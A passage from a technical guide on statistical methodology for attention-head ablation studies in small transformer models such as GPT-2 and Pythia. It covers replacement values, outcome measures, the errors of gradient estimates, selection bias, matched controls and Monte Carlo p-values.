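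#### Zero and mean ablation

Zero has no special status for a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it neutral. A detail of the software shows how arbitrary it is. In GPT-2 and Pythia, each head adds a fixed vector, the value bias, to all its value vectors. The attention weights sum to one, so this bias comes through the averaging unchanged and ends up as the same constant in the head's output at every position:

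$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j + b_V$$

An attention head's value bias adds the same constant to the head's output on every input. By default, TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, moves this constant into the bias of the whole attention layer, which doesn't change the model's predictions. Zero ablation then deletes the constant in the Hugging Face version of the model but keeps it in the TransformerLens version, so the same head can have two different zero-ablation scores. Mean ablation gives the same score in both versions because the constant is part of the mean.

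Mean ablation requires choosing a dataset to average over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses an average from the last token of prompts in 29 training tasks when testing on few-shot prompts, and an average from natural text when testing the same heads on ordinary documents. In the copying task, an average over copying prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, possibly including a signal that the text has begun to repeat. An average over ordinary text mostly lacks that signal, so ablating with that average may produce a larger score.

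Token positions also affect the score. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, but when prompts differ in length, only a few reach the last positions. If only one prompt is that long, the mean there is that prompt's own value, so substituting it removes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also leave the first position alone when zeroing a head. It holds the same start marker in every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt, and heads often attend to it when nothing else is relevant. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* zeroes heads at every position. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different scores.

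#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ stands in for the head, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes it. If a method draws its replacement $A$ without regard to the prompt, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose their replacement value independently of the prompt. Optimal ablation therefore never gives a higher score than they do, at least on the prompts and loss used to choose its constant, $a^*$. Because this constant also gives the model no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute the entire difference in score to spoofing.

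Finding $a^*$ takes some training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate prompts no longer improves. Li and Janson concede that the fitted constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, in which case the score understates the head's normal contribution.

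#### How much the replacement changes the ranking

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, scoring all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 33% of the mean-ablation score, 18% of the resample-ablation score and 11% of the zero-ablation score. By their reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's zero-ablation score is due to spoofing.

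They also checked each ranking against counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This causes few clashes because the two sentences share almost all their tokens. Optimal ablation came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.91, followed by mean and resample ablation at 0.83. Zero ablation was the outlier at 0.59. Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, and it can't be used for tasks that lack such matching sentences.

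More recent comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement value matters less for components with very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school math problems. Performance on those problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, and the margins of error overlap. However, the heads came from a search that used zero ablation, so the comparison could not reveal heads that matter only under mean ablation. On a factual recall task in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided the model into 24 groups of components and found that the MLP of layer 0 ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt. This is reassuring about the top-ranked component but is little evidence that a head ranked fifth or tenth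 would keep its rank.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) has the newest comparison of zero, mean and resample ablation. When a set of identified components was ablated, the three methods gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When everything except those components was ablated, 33% of the predictions were preserved with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. Scoring one head ablates only a small part of the model, so it is more like the first experiment than the second.

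No replacement is best for every purpose. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test because mean ablation often failed to separate groups of heads clearly in preliminary experiments. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head's complete output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, with four kinds of replacement, to test whether the scores could identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The AUC was between 0.60 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, so the choice of replacement mattered, but none of the four made single-head scores a good way to find backup heads.

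For a flagged head in Pythia-160M, mean ablation is a sensible default, with zero and resample ablation as checks. The resample score varies with the sampled value, so it should be an average over several draws. If the head ranks high under all three methods, the flag does not depend on the choice of replacement. If it ranks high only under zero ablation, later layers may just rely on the constant part of its output, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about which word to copy. This could be true of Huang's top five heads, because the study used only zero ablation and four of the five are in layers 0 and 1, where removing a constant affects nearly the whole model.

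### The outcome measure

Accuracy is the most familiar performance measure, but it is the least useful for scoring a head because it changes only when the model's top choice switches between right and wrong. Huang's experiments include an example at each end of the scale.

On simple additions, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the answers right. No ablation can lower that, so every head would have an accuracy score of zero or less. On the copying prompts, the model got 99.5% right, although the correct word's typical probability was only 0.44, because the rest of the probability was spread over many other words. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the correct word's log probability by 0.41 nats on average, which would take 0.44 down to 0.29. The correct word can easily still rank first at 0.29, and then accuracy does not change.

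Log-probability registers changes in both situations, but changes at the floor may not mean much. The typical probability of a correct sum was about 0.0006. An ablation that lowered it to 0.0003 would score 0.69 nats, more than the average for the top five copying heads, even though the model cannot do the task. Pythia-160M has the same problem with repeated random tokens, which it copies very poorly. A flag from such prompts might reflect how the model handles strange text rather than how it copies. It is better to use sequences of common words and to check, before ablating, that the intact model usually continues them correctly.

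The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of one chosen wrong token. Softmax divides all probabilities by the same total, which cancels when two tokens are compared:

$$\ln p_{\text{Mary}} - \ln p_{\text{John}} = \text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}}$$

The logit difference therefore depends only on how the model weighs the two names against each other. This suits indirect object identification, where the choice between the names is the whole point. But the difference has two terms, and either can move. Consider a vocabulary of three words and two heads, A and B:

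| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Head A ablated | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Head B ablated | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.26 |

Ablating head A halves the logit difference, from 2 to 1, because head A was suppressing the logit of "John". The logit of "Mary" does not change, and its log-probability falls by just 0.14 nats. Someone who saw only the logit difference might mistake head A for a name mover, a head that raises the logit of the correct name. Ablating head B leaves the logit difference at 2, so head B scores zero on that measure, but the log-probability of "Mary" falls by 0.94 nats because "the" is now the most likely token. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs to record the separate logits as well as their difference.

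A copying task has no obvious wrong answer to subtract. Another word from the same sequence is a good choice because the difference then measures whether the head helps the model pick the right word from the sequence, rather than any word that has already appeared. If the wrong answer were a random vocabulary word, either kind of help would raise the difference.

Li and Janson use a fourth measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the intact model, $p$, and the ablated model, $q$:

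$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\text{tokens } t} p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL divergence takes the whole vocabulary into account, so it uses more information from each prompt than the probability of one token does. Because it is never negative, it can show that a head matters to the model's output, but not whether the head was helping. A name mover and a negative name mover both get positive scores, since removing either changes the predictions.

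For the layer 3 head, log-probability is the best main measure because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison and it keeps the sign of the change. The logit difference helps explain what changed. Accuracy on the intact model shows whether the task was worth using.

### Exact scores and gradient estimates

Some published "ablation scores" come from experiments in which nobody ablated the heads. In a large model with many components, one run per component becomes expensive, and researchers often use attribution patching instead. Write $a$ for the head's normal output, $\delta$ for the replacement minus $a$, and $M$ for the performance measure. The exact effect and its estimate are

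$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

and the ablation score is $-\Delta$. The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives the slope of the performance measure at the head's normal output. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, yields the gradient for every head at once. The estimate amounts to measuring the response to a tiny dose of ablation and assuming that the full dose acts in proportion.

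#### How saturation misleads the estimate

That assumption fails badly when a later head's attention is saturated, with nearly all of its weight on one token. *AtP* (2024) notes that if only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

Suppose an induction head's attention score for the correct token exceeds the log-sum-exp of its scores for all other tokens by 6. The head then puts a weight of $\sigma(6) = 0.9975$ on the correct token. Suppose also that ablating an earlier previous-token head lowers the correct token's score by 8. The weight then falls to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, a drop of 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so a linear estimate based on that slope gives a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The true drop is about 45 times as large.

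The same curve can also lead a gradient estimate to flag a head wrongly. If the attention score starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, the estimate predicts that lowering the score by 8 units will reduce the attention weight by 2. An attention weight cannot fall by more than 1, and the true drop is just under 0.5. Gradient estimates can therefore understate the effect of a head that matters or overstate the effect of one that matters less.

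*AtP* deals with saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This greatly reduced the number of important components that the estimates missed, and required less computation than two extra runs of the model. However, the correction applies only to queries and keys that the experimenter changes directly. It does not cover a layer 3 head's effect on the keys of later heads, because that effect passes through the residual stream.

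#### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimates with exact measurements in models from five families. In GPT-2 small, the estimate understated L4H11's effect on indirect object identification by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th among the heads, while exact patching ranked it 7th. This is the previous-token head that barely affects copying when ablated alone. It can therefore look minor for two unrelated reasons, a low exact score on copying and a wrong estimate on indirect object identification.

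The estimates rank heads poorly in Pythia-410M, a larger relative of Pythia-160M. Zhang and Wang report a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.35 between estimated and exact effects, which means that the estimates put about two-thirds of head pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing.

They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. To second order, it is

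$$\Delta - \hat\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ and describes how the slope itself changes. Adding this term to the estimate moved L4H11 up to 12th. But on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of exact effects, because the changes in activation were too large for a second-order formula. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error down to 18%, not far below where it started.

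Using more prompts does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component's error tends to recur across prompts with the same sign. A head whose effect the gradient overestimates on one prompt is therefore likely to stay overestimated in the average over a thousand. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They measure a few prompts or components exactly and use the errors to correct the remaining estimates. On a factual recall task, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%.

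#### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients are a more careful kind of estimate. Instead of using the slope at the starting point, they average the slopes at several points on the way from $a$ to $a+\delta$. With enough points, the average gives the exact effect, because

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

In the first attention example, the path from 6 to −2 crosses the steep part of the curve, which the slope at 6 doesn't capture. Zhang and Wang applied the method to one head at a time with ten points. The error for the top five components fell from 18% to 3% on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. Since the formula is exact in the limit, an error this large suggests either that there are very abrupt changes along the path or that the gradients describe a different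 change from the one made in the exact experiment.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is a popular method for finding circuits. It gradually changes the whole input from one prompt to another, so all the components change together. The slope for a layer 3 head is therefore measured in a model whose other heads have changed too. This can work well for finding connections, but it does not estimate the effect of ablating one head while everything before it stays normal.

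#### When to measure exactly

To warn of unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of its warnings were correct. The ratio is useful when a model has too many components to measure exactly, but it is unnecessary for a flagged head, which can be measured exactly with just one more run over the prompts.

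In a model as small as Pythia-160M, there is little reason to estimate ablation scores from gradients, because it is easy to measure all 144 heads exactly. Huang's complete study of GPT-2 small, with two tasks, both cuts and the matched controls, took 199 seconds on a computer without a GPU. Measuring only the flagged head would correct an overestimate of its score but would not reveal heads whose estimated scores were too low.

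### A checklist for the layer 3 head

1. Cut at the input of `attention.dense`, and confirm that removing one head changes nearly all 768 numbers in the attention layer's output.
2. Choose prompts that the intact model usually gets right, without relying on random tokens.
3. Score all 144 heads by log-probability under mean ablation, then repeat with zero and resample ablation. Treat a flag that appears only with zeros as doubtful.
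4. Write down which dataset supplied the means and which token positions the ablation covered.
5. For the flagged head, record the logits of the correct word and the main wrong answers separately.
6. If the flag came from a gradient estimate, discard the estimated ranking and use the exact one.

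## Comparing the flagged head with chance, other heads and other tasks

A correctly measured score can still mislead, because the experimenter picked out the layer 3 head for its high score. The score may be high only because of the particular prompts used, other heads in the layer may score nearly as high, or removing the head may make the model worse at every task. Checking each possibility requires a different comparison.

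### Why the top score shrinks

The measured score of head $h$ is its true average effect $\theta_h$ plus noise from the prompts that happened to be in the sample:

$$s_h = \theta_h + \varepsilon_h$$

Imagine 144 heads whose removal has no effect at all, so every score is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores average zero, but anyone who ranks them looks at the largest. For $n$ independent normal draws, the expected largest value is

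$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $n = 144$ this is about $2.6\,\sigma$. If a head's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.03, and the top head will score about 0.08 nats while doing nothing. On new prompts its expected score is zero. (In practice all heads share the same prompts, so their errors overlap and the inflation is somewhat smaller.)

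Real heads do differ, so the top score usually shrinks only part of the way. If the true scores vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and both they and the noise are roughly normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_h \mid s_h] = \mu + r\,(s_h - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and an average score of 0.03, a head that scored 0.20 should score about 0.115 next time. The experimenter can estimate $r$ by scoring every head on two separate batches of prompts, because $r$ equals the expected correlation between the two sets of scores.

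Chance most affects rankings based on few observations. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied how Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. One ranking of heads used only the choices of a code's first letter within a single summary, typically 19 of them. Another, shared ranking averaged over 100 summaries. On the original choices, removing the top eight heads destroyed 63% of the model's preference for its chosen letter with the single-summary ranking and 62% with the shared one. Saha Roy then copied the eight heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary. The heads from the shared ranking restored 67% of the original choice, but those from the single-summary ranking restored only 45%. Saha Roy attributes the difference to the single-summary ranking picking up heads that mattered on those few choices by chance.

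### Choosing on one set of prompts and measuring on another

The remedy is to choose the head on discovery prompts and measure it on held-out prompts, with the split fixed before anything is scored. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark for decisions that rest on interpretability results, makes this a general rule. Copying prompts are easy to generate, so the experimenter can use a fresh batch for the measurement instead of giving up half of a small sample.

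A bootstrap interval then shows how precise the held-out score is:

1. Draw $N$ prompts at random, with replacement, from the $N$ held-out prompts.
2. Average the head's effect over that draw.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval.

The same calculation on the discovery prompts would give a misleading interval for the chosen head, because the interval would surround the inflated score. If all 144 heads' scores were pure noise, about seven intervals would exclude zero by chance, and the top head's interval would do so about 97% of the time.

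The bootstrap assumes the units it draws are independent. Saha Roy resampled whole discharge summaries because choices within one summary are related. Likewise, if one word sequence in a copying task supplies several test positions, the bootstrap should draw whole sequences.

Prompts no longer count as held out once someone has used them to choose between heads. If the layer 3 head does poorly on the held-out prompts and the experimenter moves on to the second-ranked head, testing that head requires new prompts.

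### Differing from zero and standing out among heads

An interval that excludes zero shows that removing the head changes performance. This is a low bar, because removing almost any head changes something.

Saha Roy demonstrated this at random positions in the model's written reasoning, away from any code, where the model was making no coding decision. The "correct" answer was a random letter. The usual procedure still found 309 heads with a significantly positive effect and 282 with a significantly negative one, even after correcting for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The effects were real because some heads sharpen or flatten the model's predictions for letters in general, so removing them changes any letter's score at any position. Saha Roy also points out that some head will always come first in a ranking of 1,600.

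Saha Roy subtracted each head's average effect at these empty positions from its average effect at real decisions. When one half of the empty positions was tested against the other half, there were no false discoveries. For the first letter of a code, however, 429 heads still had a positive effect and 546 a negative one, together 61% of all heads. The subtraction corrected the count of significant heads in this model, but the ten highest-ranked heads kept their ranks.

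More prompts make it easier to show that a head's score differs from zero, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts. With enough prompts, even a head whose removal raises the loss by 0.001 nats will have a score significantly different from zero. More prompts also make a head's rank more accurate, but whether the layer 3 head stands out still depends on the scores of the other heads, and Pythia-160M has only 143 others.

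Variation between identical runs also limits what a single prompt can show. On Saha Roy's hardware, six identical runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats, so an effect on one choice had to exceed about 0.14 nats to be distinguishable from zero. Three repeated runs in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, on an ordinary CPU, reproduced every saved number exactly. For Pythia-160M, running the intact model twice and comparing the results is enough to check for this variation.

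### Matched controls and their p-values

To find out whether a head or set of heads stands out, an experimenter compares it with randomly chosen heads, matched in number and layer. Matching matters because removing five heads usually does more damage than removing one, and because heads in different layers have different numbers of components downstream. Shi and colleagues similarly compare a whole proposed circuit with random ones, and they note that the rule for generating the random circuits determines how hard the test is.

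Suppose there are $B$ control draws, of which $k$ score at least as high as the candidate. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If nothing distinguishes the candidate from the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of all $B+1$ values. The probability that at most $k$ controls beat it is therefore $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this another way. Let $u$ be the unknown probability that one control beats the candidate. When there is no real difference, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of controls that beat the candidate has the distribution

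$$P(K = k) = \int_0^1 \binom{B}{k} u^k (1-u)^{B-k}\, du = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

for every $k$ from 0 to $B$.

Using $k/B$ instead gives a p-value of exactly zero when no control beats the candidate, which happens by luck with probability $1/(B+1)$. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. Similarly, testing all 144 heads with 100 draws each would produce one or two zeros by luck. Saha Roy had a related problem with bootstrap p-values, which were so coarse that a check on pure noise gave 13 discoveries, so the study used t-tests instead.

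#### One head has few possible controls

The formula works well for sets of heads, which can have millions of possible controls, but a single head has far fewer.

The layer 3 head shares its layer with 11 other heads. Even if it ranks above all of them, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so a test within the layer can never reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. Comparing it with all 143 other heads in the model lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/144, or 0.007, but those heads are not matched by layer.

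Drawing the same heads repeatedly adds no evidence. *Exact testing with random permutations (2014)* proves that $(k+1)/(B+1)$ is exact, under its assumptions, when the draws are all distinct and none repeats the original arrangement. An experimenter who makes 1,000 draws from 11 neighbors will pick each about 91 times. If the flagged head beats them all, the formula gives 1/1,001, even though the head has only ranked first among 12.

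The Bonferroni method corrects for testing many heads by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of heads, which gives 0.00035 for 144 heads. In a model with $n$ heads, ranking a head against the others can't give a p-value below $1/n$. This is 20 times the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/n$, so no head can pass, whatever the size of the model.

The comparison is still useful, because the correction for 144 tests applies when someone tests all 144 heads on the same data. If someone uses the discovery prompts to choose one head and tests only that head on the held-out prompts, a p-value of 0.007 needs no correction. With five chosen heads, the threshold would be 0.01, and only the top-ranked head in the whole model would pass, since second place gives 2/144, or 0.014.

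A rank also discards the size of the differences between scores. A layer 3 head that scores 0.40 nats when its closest neighbor scores 0.05 is far more unusual than one whose closest neighbor scores 0.38, yet both get 0.083, so it is better to report all 12 scores. Coming second is not a reason to dismiss a head, because the controls may include members of the circuit. If layer 3 contains two previous-token heads, only one can rank first. Ablating the flagged head together with the established induction heads makes larger sets of controls possible again.

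### Huang's five heads against their controls

In a second experiment, Huang tested GPT-2 small with held-out prompts and both kinds of control. The top five heads on the discovery prompts were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets, each with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, excluding the original five. There are 10,164 possible layer-matched sets, so most of the 1,000 drawn were distinct.

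In this experiment, Huang ablated heads one at a time and scored each set of five by averaging its heads' ablation scores, so the controls required no extra runs of the model. The same procedure on DistilGPT2 selected five different heads.

| Held-out result | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of head scores between discovery and held-out prompts | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Average score of the five heads, in nats (95% interval) | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
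| Average score of random sets | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Average score of layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| p-value against either kind of control | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Copying score minus arithmetic score, five heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying score minus arithmetic score, random sets | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412 nats. The 95th percentile was 0.113 nats for the random sets and 0.098 for the layer-matched ones. The five heads' top ranking was not due to a lucky choice of prompts.

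But the p-value of 0.001 shows only that head scores differ and that 100 prompts measure them well. When a ranking is this stable, the top five heads on one half of the prompts will almost certainly rank near the top on the other half, and so will beat random sets. The test would give the same result whether the five heads were essential for copying or their removal damaged the model in general.

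Huang's comparison with arithmetic addresses that second possibility. Subtracting the figures in the table shows that removing one of the five heads reduced GPT-2 small's performance on additions by an average of 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the reduction on copying. This gap between the tasks was larger than for most random sets, but 7.8% of comparisons produced one at least as large by chance. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to rerun it only once and report the result. The five heads' advantage over both kinds of control held up (p = 0.001), but the difference between copying and arithmetic fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The larger sample should have made a real difference clearer, so this is fairly good evidence against the heads consistently mattering more for copying than for arithmetic.

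The failed test is hard to interpret because GPT-2 small cannot do the additions. The successful test in DistilGPT2 has the same problem, since that model also gets none of the sums right. Huang also reported the difference between tasks only relative to random sets of heads from the whole model. Random sets from the same layers would have been a better baseline, because most of the five heads are in early layers.

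### Checking for general damage

Ablating an early head can damage many tasks at once because much of the model depends on its output. In GPT-2 small, the output of a layer 0 head feeds into 132 later heads and 12 MLPs. In Pythia-160M, the output of a layer 3 head feeds into 96 later heads and 8 MLPs. Early layers also tend to do work that any task needs, such as combining the pieces of a word or recording which tokens are next to each other. If the ablation adds an atypical vector to the residual stream, every later layer receives it, so errors can build up with depth.

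A head in the last layer lacks this reach, but it can still affect many tasks by making the output probabilities sharper or flatter. This could explain why L11H0 is one of Huang's five heads, though nobody has tested it.

An off-target task is one that the proposed circuit should not serve. For a head thought to help with copying, it should have three properties:

- The intact model can do it. Choosing between "is" and "are" after a short subject may suit Pythia-160M, but a quick test has to confirm this.
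- It uses ordinary words in sentences about as long as the copying prompts, so a difference in the scores does not come from length or rare tokens.
- Copying an earlier word does not help.

Ablation scores in nats are not directly comparable across tasks, since one task may respond more strongly to any disturbance. One solution is to compare the flagged head with the other heads in its layer on each task separately. If its score is six times the layer 3 median on copying but close to the median on verb agreement, the damage is probably specific to copying. If its score is six times the median on both tasks, the high copying score is weak evidence that the head has a specific role in copying. Several off-target tasks are better than one, because any single task may rely on some of the same components as copying.

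The experimenter can also run the intact and ablated models on a few hundred ordinary documents and compare the average loss per token. Loss on ordinary text depends on many abilities, so a large rise signals general damage. A small rise is harder to interpret, because ordinary text contains repetition, and ablating a head that only copies will also raise the loss a little. It helps to separate tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the document, such as "Potter" the second time "Harry Potter" appears, from all the rest. If the loss rises mainly on the tokens that complete a pair, the head probably serves copying. A similar rise in both groups suggests a more general role, or simple disruption.

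A head can belong to the copying circuit even if ablating it also damages other tasks, since circuits can share heads, as the induction and IOI circuits do. In Saha Roy's rankings, L39H38 came first for all three kinds of decision in medical coding. L30H11 ranked second of 1,600 when the model distinguished a code from a similar one it had mentioned earlier, but 1,500th when it chose a code's first letter. L39H38 looks shared across the decisions and L30H11 looks specialized, but both contribute to the model's choices.

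If removing a head harms every task, the head could be passing on information that copying and the other tasks all need, or its removal could be disrupting later layers. Ablation scores on more tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Closure tests on groups of heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used random controls to test groups of heads that were not drawn from an ablation ranking. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head put on any one token, and counted the head as active if that weight exceeded the head's own median. Xu then divided the heads into groups using a statistical model of which ones were active together, and picked the cleanest group based on its cohesion, its size and the similarity of its heads' attention patterns. Because ablation played no part in the choice, the selection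 bias described above could not inflate the ablation results.

The "closure test" zero-ablates the whole group, does the same with five random groups of equal size, and computes

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{controls}})}$$

for the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B (an openly released model of similar size) and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of the many small MLPs in a layer.

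| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss, group | Change in loss, controls (mean ± sd) | z for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic copying | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic copying | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE, natural text with similar routing | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

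Xu counts the first four groups as passes, though the second is a weak one. The evidence is weaker than the z-scores suggest. With only five controls, a Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 1/6, and the estimated standard deviation is very uncertain. If the control effects are normal, a t-distribution accounts for that uncertainty and gives a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.07 for a z of about 2. Xu points out that loss rose less in the test with a z of 36 than in the first test, and that the z-score is so large because the five controls happened to have very similar effects.

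The choice of controls may matter even more. In the two synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the same layers as the group. In the natural-text tests they came from anywhere in the model, while the OLMo group was entirely in layers 0 and 1 and the Pythia group in layers 0 to 3. Ablating random layer 0 heads in OLMo raised the loss by an average of 0.60 in the first test, so early heads can have a large effect without belonging to a special group. The natural-text results, which are the most impressive, therefore still need a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

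OLMo's accuracy on the synthetic tests was 1% before any ablation, and its loss was 9.5 nats, so a further rise in loss after ablation is weak evidence about copying.

The natural-text results also show that zero change in loss can be a poor baseline. Removing random heads lowered the loss in both models, perhaps because the intact models were often confidently wrong on this text and ablation made them less certain. Removing the Pythia group raised the loss by just 0.05 nats, but removing random groups lowered it by 0.24, a difference of 0.29 nats.

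In the same test, the logit of the correct token fell by 3.0, for a z-score of −52.5. Xu takes this as a sign that the group matters a great deal but later layers partly make up for its loss. A simpler explanation for most of the gap between the logit and the loss is that the other logits may have fallen too. Lowering every logit by 3 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a large drop in one logit means little unless the others fall less. The group does have a real effect, but the evidence for it is the fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%, not the drop in the raw logit.

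In OLMoE, Xu found no stable groups of heads until splitting the texts by how the model routed them. One subset then gave a grouping whose agreement with the heads' known attention patterns was 3 standard deviations above that of random splits. But the 22-head group clearly failed when ablated, because removing it lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on those texts and 1.25 on the others. A group can thus differ strongly from its controls in the wrong direction, and a test based only on the size of $z$ would miss this.

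Xu repeated the test on snapshots from training, using heads that had a known attention pattern by the end. Early in Pythia 1B's training, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended to the preceding token 74 times as strongly as to a comparison position, but removing them lowered the loss compared with the controls. In OLMo, removing heads that would later attend to the first token hurt accuracy before they showed that pattern. With five controls each, these results are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to treat attention patterns and ablations as substitutes for each other.

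### Third-layer heads in Pythia-14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used controls from the same layer in Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, which has only 24 heads. They studied how the model tells apart the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the ambiguous word and checked how well these distances predicted human ratings of whether the meanings were related. The model reached an $R^2$ of 0.15, meaning that the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, so it does the task poorly but better than chance.

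They chose two candidate heads in the third layer because their attention from the ambiguous word to the word before it increased as the $R^2$ rose during training. The paper calls them (3,1) and (3,2), counting from 1; counting from 0, they are L2H0 and L2H1. By the end of training, L2H1's average attention weight on the disambiguating word was 0.76. They used the layer's other two heads as controls, in case any change to that layer would lower performance.

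Rivière and Trott used a different intervention from the ablations described so far. They set a head's query and key matrices to zero, so the head can no longer attend selectively but still moves information. In a second version, they reset the matrices to their values at the first training step. They applied both versions at every training snapshot.

Changing the candidate heads reduced performance more than changing the controls. When the matrices were zeroed, $R^2$ fell by an average of 0.03 more than with the controls, and the model kept 21 percentage points less of its intact performance. When the matrices were reset, these differences were 0.05 and 33 points. These are large effects for a model with an $R^2$ of 0.15.

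Rivière and Trott report p-values below 0.001, but these come from a regression that treats snapshots from one training run as separate observations. The p-values show that the gap between candidates and controls persists through training, but they cannot show that the two candidates would stand out among many heads, because the layer has only four. Four heads form six possible pairs, so ranking the pairs cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

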